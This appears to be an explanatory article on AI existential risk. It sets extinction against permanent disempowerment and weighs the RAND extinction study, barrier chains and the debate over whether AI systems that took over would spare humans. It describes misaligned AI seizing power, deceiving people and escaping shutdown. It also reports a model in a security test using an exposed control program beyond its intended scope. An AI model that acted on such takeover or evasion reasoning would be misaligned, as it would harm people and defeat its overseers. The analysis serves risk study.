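# Human extinction or disempowerment from advanced AI: how likely each is, and why safety is hard to prove in advance

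## The outcomes being compared

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction, or leave people alive but without power over their own future. Most of the concern is about systems not yet built. Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the view that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Researchers disagree widely about how large the risk is, partly because they have different outcomes in mind.

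The best-known survey question on the subject combines two outcomes. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions, which covered future AI advances in general, human inability to control advanced AI systems, or AI advances within the next 100 years. All three versions combined the two outcomes, so a researcher who sees a 10% chance that everyone dies can give the same answer as one who sees a 10% chance that everyone lives comfortably under machine rule. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general version word for word to 241 language models (the kind of system behind chatbots), so the models' answers are ambiguous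 in the same way.

The headlines of September 2026 were about death. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "AI could kill all humans" in a post that the Los Angeles Times quoted in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he meant literally everyone would die. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, listed the safety researcher Paul Christiano among the people backing the extinction warning, but Christiano's quoted words were about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". That is a different claim, because people can irreversibly lose control of their future and still survive.

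The informal term p(doom), meaning a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe from AI, is also ambiguous. According to Axios, some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

### Extinction, collapse, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

**Human extinction** means that no living human remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term in this strict biological sense and points out that this makes extinction a demanding claim to support. People live all over the planet, they depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some of them could adapt after modern institutions had gone. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a disaster that killed 99.99% of them would still leave 830,000. An argument that AI could cause extinction must therefore explain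 why these survivors would die too, not only how AI could wreck the world economy or kill billions.

**Civilizational collapse** is a large and lasting loss of the organization, technology, economic capacity and institutions that sustain global civilization. Sienicki and Sienicki propose no numerical threshold for it. Large populations could survive a collapse, and their descendants might rebuild after generations or centuries. The collapse is irreversible only if the means of rebuilding are permanently lost. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that also ruins the environment, so that civilization can never recover.

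**Disempowerment** means that humans survive but lose the ability to decide how their societies and their long-term future go. Sienicki and Sienicki judge this by whether people can still shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements under which AI operates. People can do this without supervising every action or understanding every component. A city that lets software run its traffic lights is not disempowered, because it can switch the software off, replace it or vote out the officials who bought it. Formal powers don't guarantee control, since a parliament could keep voting after its votes had stopped changing anything.

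**Existential catastrophe**, the broadest of the four terms, is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is locked into a terrible form. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* applies the term to gradual declines as well as to sudden disasters with a clear start and end. Usage varies among specialists. The review article *Extinction of the human species* uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably because it deals only with scenarios that bear on extinction. A reader who does the same when reading about AI will take "existential" to mean that everyone dies.

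In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives two reasons not to define existential catastrophe simply as human extinction. First, humanity will go extinct at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will eventually stop supporting life, so the catastrophe has to be extinction that comes too early. Second, the definition leaves out futures that many analysts fear about as much, such as a permanent global tyranny in which most people live badly. One remedy she examines is to count any event that is close to premature extinction in badness, or worse.

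Because of the word "similarly" in the survey question, respondents also have to decide for themselves which losses of power are as severe as extinction, and that takes a moral judgment as well as a forecast. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about how bad extinction would be. Some theories of population ethics leave this unclear, and views that put great weight on preventing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction would be bad at all.

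### Deaths, authority and the way back

Losses of control over AI can differ in how many people die, how much authority the living lose, and whether anyone can reverse the loss. One of these does not determine the others. For example, a war could kill billions but leave the survivors free to govern themselves, while humans could lose all say to AI systems without anyone dying, and either outcome could be temporary.

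Of the three, reversibility is the hardest to judge because it depends on what happens next. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a state of the world by its biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency, but warn that no such description can establish permanence. Two societies might have lost the same amount of control, while only one kept the knowledge and institutions to win it back. A claim that a loss is permanent therefore needs more than evidence that the loss is severe.

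"Partial" causes confusion because people use it to answer two of these questions. A "partial catastrophe" may mean one that stops short of extinction, or one in which humans keep some of their authority. If an AI governed every country and fed everybody, the catastrophe would be partial in the first sense but complete in the second. **Partial disempowerment** should mean only that humans keep real authority over some matters, places or institutions but not others. They might run their own towns and courts while AI systems control armies and energy supplies. **Permanent disempowerment** is disempowerment from which humans have no realistic way back, and it can be partial or complete. Permanent partial disempowerment is an existential catastrophe only if humans have lost most of their potential.

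### Hard cases

Suppose a few thousand people survive a catastrophe in shelters. Civilization has collapsed, but humanity is not extinct, however small the group. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether the survivors or their descendants can rebuild. If AI systems control everything outside the shelters, the survivors are disempowered as well. If the group dies out forty years later, extinction happens then.

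Humans could be healthy and well fed but have no say in anything that matters. If they could never regain that say, they would be permanently and completely disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki would class this as existential provided the loss is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future, which they concede involves judgments about which forms of influence matter. Someone who cares only about welfare could dispute that classification, because this world might have considerable value, whereas Ord's dystopia has little or none. Someone who thinks self-government is a large part of what makes a future worth having would call it a catastrophe, even if the two agreed on every fact about it. Permanent and severe disempowerment is usually grouped with extinction, as in the survey question, so whether this world belongs in that group depends on a moral judgment about what counts as "severe".

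Uploading complicates the definition of extinction. An upload would be a working computer copy of a person's mind, which nobody can make today. If every human became an upload and no biological human remained, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, whether or not people had consented. Consent would still matter greatly to whether humans had kept control of their future. If people chose freely to upload, and the copies were conscious and ran their own affairs, humanity would arguably have decided its own future. Greaves holds that replacing humans with another kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so long as the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. This outcome would then be extinction without existential catastrophe. If AI systems uploaded people by force, humans would have lost control of their future before they lost their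 bodies, and the copies might have no more say than the zoo's inhabitants. The copies might also feel nothing, in which case even a unanimous vote to upload would have ended everything of value in the human future. For any of these outcomes, one forecaster could say that humans survived as software and another that they died out. Counting only biological humans avoids this disagreement but leaves the value of the successors as a separate question.

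If AI systems took effective control of the world for ten years and humans then regained it, historians would call this temporary disempowerment, perhaps terrible but not existential unless the decade did irreparable damage. But people living in year five would not know that the control would end. Greaves discusses a similar case, an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover that seems very likely to be permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that actually destroys most of the future's value, people living under the regime cannot be certain that one has happened. Greaves tentatively prefers to define it by loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. On that definition, the takeover could count as a catastrophe on the day it happened, even if the regime later fell. In ordinary talk, people switch between the two definitions. A judgment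 that there is no way back rests on limited information, and failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

The last outcome is an infertile population, in which everyone is alive but nobody can have children. Sienicki and Sienicki firmly distinguish this from completed extinction, because inferring extinction from infertility requires assumptions about biology, the technology that remains and what people might do with it. A population with working laboratories might find a remedy, but without a remedy the last person would die in roughly a century. A probability of extinction therefore needs a deadline. A forecaster who expected this outcome should say that extinction will not happen in the next ten years but probably will in the next two hundred. Hubinger spoke of a decade, while one version of the survey question has a limit of 100 years and the other two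 have none.

### Misalignment, takeover and conditional probability

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. It does not have to be conscious or hate anyone. Developers shape modern AI systems largely by training, which rewards some outputs over others. A trained system's aims can resemble the intended ones in the situations its developers checked but diverge from them elsewhere. Most misalignment is a nuisance, but the worry is about very capable systems, because more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference would help them pursue almost any aim.

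**AI takeover** is the extreme version of that worry, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power against the will of humans. The term does not cover a dictator who seizes power with the help of obedient AI, because that AI is doing what its user intended. It also does not cover gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any seizure of power. AI systems that took over might kill all humans, some or none.

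To keep the chance of a takeover apart from the chance of dying in one, forecasters use conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Say that it rains on 10% of days and that traffic jams form on half of the rainy days. The probability of a jam given rain is 50%, and the probability that a day has both rain and a jam is 10% × 50% = 5%. To get the total for jams, one adds the dry days that have them. The same bookkeeping works for extinction caused by AI:

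P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(extinction by other AI-related routes)

Here "other routes" must mean extinction without a takeover; otherwise the sum counts the same deaths twice. Every term must also use the same deadline. The conditional probability already includes any connection between takeover and extinction, so the multiplication does not assume that they are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate a civilization-scale catastrophe from the existential outcomes that may follow it, and they insist that anyone who drops the second term must explicitly assume it is zero.

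The list of causes that Kauk gave the language models, adapted from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a reasonable starting point for deciding what belongs in that second term. Terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen. Military competition could lead to automated warfare in which an accident escalates out of control. A careless company could suffer a catastrophic accident or let somebody steal a dangerous system. The remaining cause on the list, rogue AI, mostly belongs with takeover, but the other causes could lead to takeover too. Competition might push a company to release the system that takes over, or a stolen model might do so. A scenario counts as takeover if misaligned AI systems end up with the power, whatever the initial cause.

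### The same p(doom) with different forecasts

Two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, both put p(doom) at 20%, where "doom" means extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI this century. All the numbers in this example are invented, and for simplicity it assumes that any takeover with survivors is permanent.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 16% | 16% |
| Extinction given takeover | 75% | 12.5% |
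| Extinction through takeover | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction by other AI-related routes | 1% | 1% |
| **Extinction in total** | **13%** | **3%** |
| Permanent disempowerment after takeover | 4% | 14% |
| Permanent disempowerment without takeover | 3% | 3% |
| **p(doom)** | **20%** | **20%** |

Ana thinks extinction is more than four times as likely as Ben does. They agree about the chance of a takeover and about everything that could go wrong without one, and disagree only about what AI systems would do with humans after taking over. p(doom) does not reflect this difference. Ben's p(doom) would still be 20% if he adopted Ana's view, but it would drop to 3% if he kept all his beliefs and redefined "doom" as extinction.

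## Whether an AI could kill every human

An AI system that set out to kill everyone would still need a way to do it, and extinction is much harder to cause than the collapse of civilization. Civilization can collapse because its systems depend on one another. Communications need electricity, logistics need communications, and people need logistics to get food and medicine. Sienicki and Sienicki cite modelling work in which networks that depend on one another break down more easily than the same networks would separately. A large enough failure can therefore spread without further action by anyone, but only to places that depend on the failing systems. A village that grows its own food and gets little from the grid loses little when the grid goes down, so the AI would need another way to kill the people there.

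*Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe that reached almost everyone would still have to leave the few survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It would also have to happen faster than people could learn about the threat and respond. People who hear of a plague stay away from strangers, and people whose land becomes too hot move somewhere cooler. The last survivors are likely to be the most remote or the most careful, so each further step towards extinction is harder than the one before. The article nevertheless allows that some possible catastrophes are too large for humans to avoid or defend against at present.

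### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report published in May 2025 by the American research institute RAND, examines whether an AI could overcome these obstacles. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, wrote it with an engineer and a mathematician, and summarized it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try. They studied how extinction might happen rather than how likely it was, because they doubted that numerical forecasts were much use to policymakers. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", then tried to disprove it using three dangers commonly regarded as existential: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet.

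Vermeer's team judged nuclear weapons the least likely route to extinction. Even if an AI could launch every warhead in existence, they thought the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. This contradicts what a CNN report, republished by Scripps News, described as the general understanding that the world's arsenals could kill everyone. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team's report at length, they found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.

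The team could not tell whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. They thought an engineered pandemic could be far deadlier than any natural one, but some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach those communities afterwards or kill them some other way. A few thousand survivors could be enough to revive the species eventually.

The third scenario, deliberate heating of the planet, challenged the hypothesis most. Ordinary climate change, even if an AI sped it up, would leave some habitable places, if only near the poles. Deliberate heating on a much larger scale might leave none. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Dispersal would not protect people in this case, because changing the whole environment could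 kill them without anyone having to track them down.

The study does not show that extinction by AI is impossible, and Vermeer doesn't claim that it does. He wrote that the idea is not absurd. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis hard to disprove, since a physically possible scenario would not be enough if AI's role in it was uncertain. The study does give good reason not to assume that an AI able to start a nuclear war could also kill everyone.

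Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things in any of the scenarios, and would fail if it lacked one of them:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice what is happening;
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have gone.

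The first of the four concerns motive. The last creates a problem for the attacker, because people run the power stations and data centres on which AI depends. According to The Sociable, the team expected that this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, while the AI still had survivors to find. Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

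Two other points in the report are less reassuring. An attacker could combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone. A catastrophe that left enough people to continue the species might still lead to extinction, because a small, impoverished population would be less able to withstand the next natural disaster.

### A chain of barriers

Vermeer's team started by asking how far each danger could go, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki start by asking what would have to go wrong with the protections. Their illustrative sequence for a misaligned AI has six barriers.

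| Barrier | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Alignment | The system does not respect the objectives or limits its designers intended |
| Evaluation | Tests miss a dangerous ability, or managers override an accurate result |
| Containment | The system has too much access, or people act on its harmful outputs |
| Governance | A company or government allows deployment despite a known hazard |
| Intervention | Nobody recognizes the danger, or nobody can stop it in time |
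| Preservation and recovery | Survivors cannot keep themselves alive or restore what they have lost |

The order can vary, and some routes skip a barrier. For example, a person could use an obedient AI to do harm even if alignment hasn't failed. For extinction, the last barrier has to fail so completely that no one survives.

Evidence about one barrier is little help in assessing the others. A laboratory that finds its tests missed a dangerous ability has learned about its evaluations, but not about whether engineers could shut the system down. Shutdown works if people identify the danger in time, can reach the machines, and can stop them without creating a worse hazard. These conditions often hold for one model on known servers, but they are harder to meet when copies run in several countries or when hospitals depend on the service. Shutting down the model also does not undo what people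 and other software have already done with its outputs. Similarly, a study of cascading power cuts is evidence that failures spread, but showing that they could kill every human would take a separate argument.

Sienicki and Sienicki put no number on any of these barriers. An invented example shows why the numbers would need care. Suppose a dangerous process has begun and three protections remain: monitoring, shutdown and the survival of isolated communities. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the chance that all three fail is

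10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is far more capable than its developers believe. If it is, each protection fails 55% of the time; if it isn't, each fails 5% of the time. Each protection still fails 10% of the time overall, because 10% × 55% plus 90% × 5% is 10%. Anyone who examined the protections one at a time would notice no difference from the first case. But if the failures are independent within each of the two possibilities, the chance that all three fail is now

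(10% × 55% × 55% × 55%) + (90% × 5% × 5% × 5%) ≈ 1.7%,

which is about 17 times higher. The multiplication rule still works, provided that each number takes account of the failures before it:

P(all three fail) = P(monitoring fails) × P(shutdown fails, given that monitoring failed) × P(no community survives, given that both failed)

With the figures above, the result is 10% × 32.5% × 51.5%, again about 1.7%. Each probability is higher than the one before because a failure of monitoring is a sign that the AI may be more capable than anyone thought. The first calculation mistakenly used 10% three times.

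In practice, safeguards can fail together because they rely on the same communications, the same institutions or the same mistaken technical assumption. A communications failure could keep monitors from seeing the problem, delay the shutdown and cut off help to survivors at the same time, so counting safeguards is a poor way to judge how safe an arrangement is.

A long chain of steps can also make the risk look too low. Multiplying enough fractions together makes almost any disaster look negligible, but the result applies only to the route described, and the total risk includes every other route. Vermeer's team examined three routes. Even if they had firmly established that the risk from all three was zero, that would not be an estimate of the risk from the others.

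### Methods that nobody can name

Nate Soares argues that the routes left out are the ones that matter, because an AI able to improve itself without human help would find strategies humans can't imagine. He therefore considers it beside the point to ask which existing weapon it would use. According to the CNN report on Scripps News, he worries about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, answered the objection that software can't act physically. He said people already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and a much smarter system could trick someone into doing the dangerous physical work.

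Soares also described how an AI might come to manage without people, the fourth item on the RAND list. Once robots can build energy infrastructure and the factories that make more robots, he said, it may be too late for humans to switch the AI off. Robots cannot do this yet, and CNN noted that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own schedule for bringing even ordinary humanoid robots to market.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, made a related argument against RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It saw no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods chosen by people less intelligent than it is. It also argued that an AI could take control before killing everyone, since conquerors seldom begin by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed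 about 1,150 people, or roughly 0.01% of the population by the group's calculation. An AI that gained control through a similar surrender could then kill the survivors by any means and over any length of time.

Rotterdam shows that taking control can require far fewer deaths than extermination. It doesn't show that an AI could take control, since the Germans already had an army in the country. The argument about time is sound, though, because people would have to hide for good from a permanent ruler with its own industry, rather than only until a plague had passed. Isolated communities, the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's pandemic scenario, would then offer much weaker protection.

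If the killing can take centuries, however, the argument does not support a forecast of extinction within ten years, such as Evan Hubinger's. Anyone who makes such a forecast has to explain how an AI could take control, replace the human workforce, and reach and kill the last survivors within a decade.

Soares and Vermeer also disagree about whether anyone has to intend extinction. Vermeer's team thought it implausible in their three scenarios unless somebody was deliberately seeking it. Soares thinks an AI could cause it as a side effect, by remaking the world to suit computers in a way humans could not survive. They disagree partly because they start from different assumptions. Vermeer's team considered attacks on a world that people still run, where an attacker must evade them and keep operating as they die. Soares assumes an AI with enough industry to remake the planet, which could destroy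 the human habitat while pursuing other goals. His conclusion follows fairly easily from that assumption, so the assumption is the part that needs evidence.

### The objections of Xing and Khlaaf

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that intelligence turns into physical results so easily. He compared the biological work to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can make the whole model collapse. If a good design were enough, he said, drug development would be easy. He also pointed out that some terrible weapons are rare even though information about them has been public for years, and he credited laws, policing and control of supply chains for this.

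This is good evidence that, at least for humans, knowing how to do something is far from being able to do it. It is also a reason not to treat a model's success on a written test as proof that the model could do the work. It is weaker evidence about an AI that could recruit many helpers and learn from repeated failures. But those helpers would still face the supply controls and the police, and neither Soares nor Larsen has shown how an AI would get past these obstacles every time.

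Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety engineering at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in the CNN report on Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could show them to be wrong. Otherwise, she said, they resemble religious arguments. Her criticism applies to arguments that leave the method unnamed, because however many ways of killing everyone are ruled out, a believer can answer that a superintelligence would think of another. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* concedes much of this. It calls its own scenario speculative and says that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. One reader replied that the obvious first step was to give an example of a strategy that works. There is a decent reason not to publish one, but outsiders then have nothing to check.

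A claim that nobody can test may still be true. The opposite claim, that no AI could ever kill everyone however capable it became, is also untestable, because no list of failed methods could establish it. Vermeer's hypothesis was more modest, and one convincing scenario would have refuted it. A prediction with a date can also be refuted. If people are still alive in 2036, anyone who said extinction by then was certain will have been wrong. But survival would not refute Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, because that estimate is consistent with a large chance that everyone lives.

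Xing accepts loose talk about superintelligence in casual conversation or a debate, but for legislation he wants a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring parts of the chain, such as how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while they can still act, and how often they then stop it. Results from today's systems might not apply to more capable ones, and none of these measurements would be a probability of extinction.

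Soares's argument assumes an AI that no longer needs people, and this assumption can be tested in a similar way. Such an AI must be able to mine, build, repair and generate power without human help, and outsiders can observe how much of that work machines do alone. If machines still needed human maintenance in ten years' time, an AI that killed its maintainers would face the problem that Vermeer's team described. Humanity's spread across the planet would be much less reassuring if machines could do without that maintenance by then.

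## Whether humans would survive an AI takeover

Suppose that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power and no longer need human workers. Given enough time they could probably kill everyone, but whether they did would depend on what they wanted and what they would give up by leaving people alive. Ana and Ben disagreed about the conditional probability that everyone dies after such a takeover.

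When writers on AI takeover say that an AI "wants" resources or "cares" about humans, they mean only that it acts to bring about certain results.

### The argument for extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares think survival very unlikely. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely", though they add that the book's title isn't a claim of complete certainty. Their argument has four premises:

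1. The AI's aims do not include human welfare.
2. More resources would help it achieve almost any aim.
3. Using the Earth's resources at full scale destroys the conditions that people need to live.
4. After a takeover, nobody can stop it.

If all four premises are true, people "die as a side effect", as Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking. The fourth follows from the definition of a takeover, but the other three need support.

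MIRI's researchers argue in *The problem* (2025) that humans would fare very badly under most of the goals that might drive a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They say most of the worlds it might try to produce could not support human life. But counting possible goals doesn't show how probable each one is, because developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well, which makes some goals more likely than others. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI can behave well in training for many reasons, most of which would not protect anyone once the AI could reshape the world.

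The premise about resources is older than the book. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) took it from a 2008 paper by Omohundro, and it is hard to dispute as a claim about what would be useful to an AI. An AI might still have modest aims and stop early. Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that companies would keep building past such an AI. If one escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the computer it had to break into failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. This is decent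 evidence that training can produce persistence on a task. It is much weaker evidence that an AI would keep gathering resources after finishing one.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes how an AI's use of resources could kill people. It could burn living things for energy to speed up its work. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, and the Earth would freeze. Soares points out that an indifferent AI could use the Earth as well as the asteroids, in response to the common reassurance that space is vast and an AI could mine asteroids instead.

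Soares also argues that an AI might kill people because they could build a second superintelligence that threatens it. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all indefinitely while they tried to evade the monitoring. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, disagreed in the comments. He reckoned that an AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that this would not take much energy compared with what a human body uses. If Shulman is right, the danger of a rival is a reason to kill people mainly early on, while the AI's hold on power is still weak.

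Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, accepts much of this. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he agrees that if AI systems had effectively all power and no motive of any kind to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. Soares acknowledged in the comments on his essay that it dealt only with a completely indifferent AI. He said the case for extinction also needs an argument that AIs won't care about people at all, and the dispute is largely about that argument.

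### What it would cost to leave people alive

Paul Christiano put the chance that a takeover kills billions closer to 50% than to 99%. In his reply to Soares's essay, he asked for quantities and guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. Most of that gain would come from speed, because building as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and an AI that kept the planet livable would have to slow down. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt likewise thinks it would probably be under a month, and very likely under a year.

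As the universe expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of range, so an AI that sets out later will reach fewer of them. But this happens over billions of years, so a month's delay makes hardly any difference. Greenblatt estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI systems would eventually control.

Some ways of keeping people alive would take more of an AI's resources than others. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, though Greenblatt still expects less than a billionth. Moving people into shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take around a trillionth. In the shelter scenario he describes, the AI could expand at full speed until it has enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moves people in, then continue expanding. An AI with a very weak motive to spare humans might therefore boil the oceans and keep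 the population indoors. Humanity would avoid extinction, though nobody in this debate regards that as a good outcome.

Christiano compared these amounts with what people spend. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year for the whole species. Societies give up far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly don't care about, and to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI even slightly like humans in this way could give up enough resources to spare humanity.

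Yudkowsky does not dispute that the cost is small. He works it out for sunlight. The Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and lies about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of the Sun's light that falls on it is

π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than half a billionth. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that much of its income. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman, is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. A low price is no reason to buy something one doesn't want.

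This is correct, and it refutes the claim that the size of the Solar System is enough to protect humanity. But it doesn't answer Christiano's argument that, because sparing humans would take so few resources, even a weak motive could be enough. One reader made this objection in a comment on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of Yudkowsky's essay, and asked him to answer Christiano directly.

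Yudkowsky also considers whether humans could survive by trading with an AI. The economic principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both countries continue to exist. When cars arrived, the work of many horses was no longer worth the cost of their feed, and their owners sent them to slaughter. If an AI could get more value from the sunlight humans use than from anything they could sell it, it would have no commercial reason to let them keep that sunlight.

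### Where a motive to spare humans could come from

The AI might come to care slightly about humans through training. Christiano thinks that minds form preferences in a messy process, and that there are many plausible ways to end up caring slightly about the civilization that created you. He could imagine the chance of this being as low as 50%, but not 10%. Greenblatt has in mind a specific kind of caring, respect for what existing intelligent beings want. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't exterminate an alien species to gain one more galaxy.

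A comment on another of Soares's essays, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, puts humans in the AI's place and imagines a weak but articulate species waiting for them to arrive. One creature hopes that the humans, who gain nothing from murder and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice, will leave its species a trillionth of the universe. Another expects the humans to have strong opinions about how the creatures' society should look. Human history offers some support for both views.

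The other possible reason for an AI to spare humans is trade with agents more powerful than the survivors. If the AI expected to meet aliens who valued living humans, it might keep some alive to sell. It might also spare humans as part of an acausal trade, in which two agents that cannot communicate each do something the other values. Each does this because it predicts that the other will reciprocate only if it does its own part.

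David Matolcsi describes one way this could work in *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI*. If humans somewhere build a superintelligence that does what they intend, they could use a small part of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. As Christiano sketched the idea, some simulated AIs would wrongly believe that they had won a real conflict, and those that treated their humans kindly would be rewarded. An AI that had just taken over the real world could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. With invented numbers, if it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of being simulated and expected a reward worth a millionth of the universe, its expected gain from sparing people would be a billionth of the universe, which could be more than what it would lose by sparing them.

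The scheme works only if the humans who keep control honour the bargain. Matolcsi worries that after a million years of safety they would see little point in giving up ten good planets for an old promise, and he wants to commit to it now, while he is still afraid. If humans keep control in very few of the possible futures, they will also have little to offer the AIs in the others.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* briefly describes a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, which involves no explicit bargain. An agent assumes that many others elsewhere make decisions in a similar way. If it spends a little on something they all value, it takes this as evidence that they are doing the same. Soares said that this idea had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely. He found it plausible that an AI might store records of human brains and sell them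 to aliens, but doubted that people had this in mind when they asked whether an AI would leave them alone.

In a later comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimated the two sources separately. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would intrinsically care enough to keep humans alive, and about a 75% chance that trade would give them enough incentive to do so, assuming they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered them more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two sources were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. Most of that comes from trade, the less familiar of the two.

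### Why a weak motive might not be enough

Greenblatt allows that a weak motive to spare humans would fail if a month's delay lost the AI more than about a millionth of what it valued. This would not take extreme impatience. An AI that valued resources half as much for each year of delay would lose about 5.6% of their value in a month, far above that threshold. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also gain less from a takeover, since much of the value would be gone before it finished, and would have more reason to accept a deal with humans beforehand. That makes a takeover by an impatient AI less likely, but it doesn't improve people's chances of surviving one.

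Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all the AIs expanded a few days sooner, the total resources they obtained would hardly change, but an AI a few days ahead of its rivals could take a much larger share. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, because he expects a single AI to get far enough ahead to end them quickly. He is more pessimistic than Christiano, but since he rejects Christiano's main reason for expecting deaths, his forecast depends more on the winning AI not caring about humans. Greenblatt adds that competition would be fatal only if the AIs could not coordinate and sparing people required each of them to give up a substantial share of resources. Even AIs that coordinated might divide the universe without considering humans.

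The AI might also have a weak preference for human survival and never act on it. Greenblatt admits that people and organizations almost never act on their smallest priorities when those have little to do with their main business, even if doing so would take few resources. He thinks this is less likely for an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion, but still possible.

One of his readers objected that an AI with a slight liking for humans might still give them nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and the AI could like the galaxy more than it likes humans.

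Another reader used invented numbers to show how large the gap can be. In this example, the AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it acquires as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people would be a loss of 8 billion units, the value of 8 million stars, so the AI would give up the Solar System to avoid it. But if the delay meant losing a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the AI would lose 100 trillion units by waiting, so it would kill everyone. It would spare them only if it valued each person at more than 12.5 stars.

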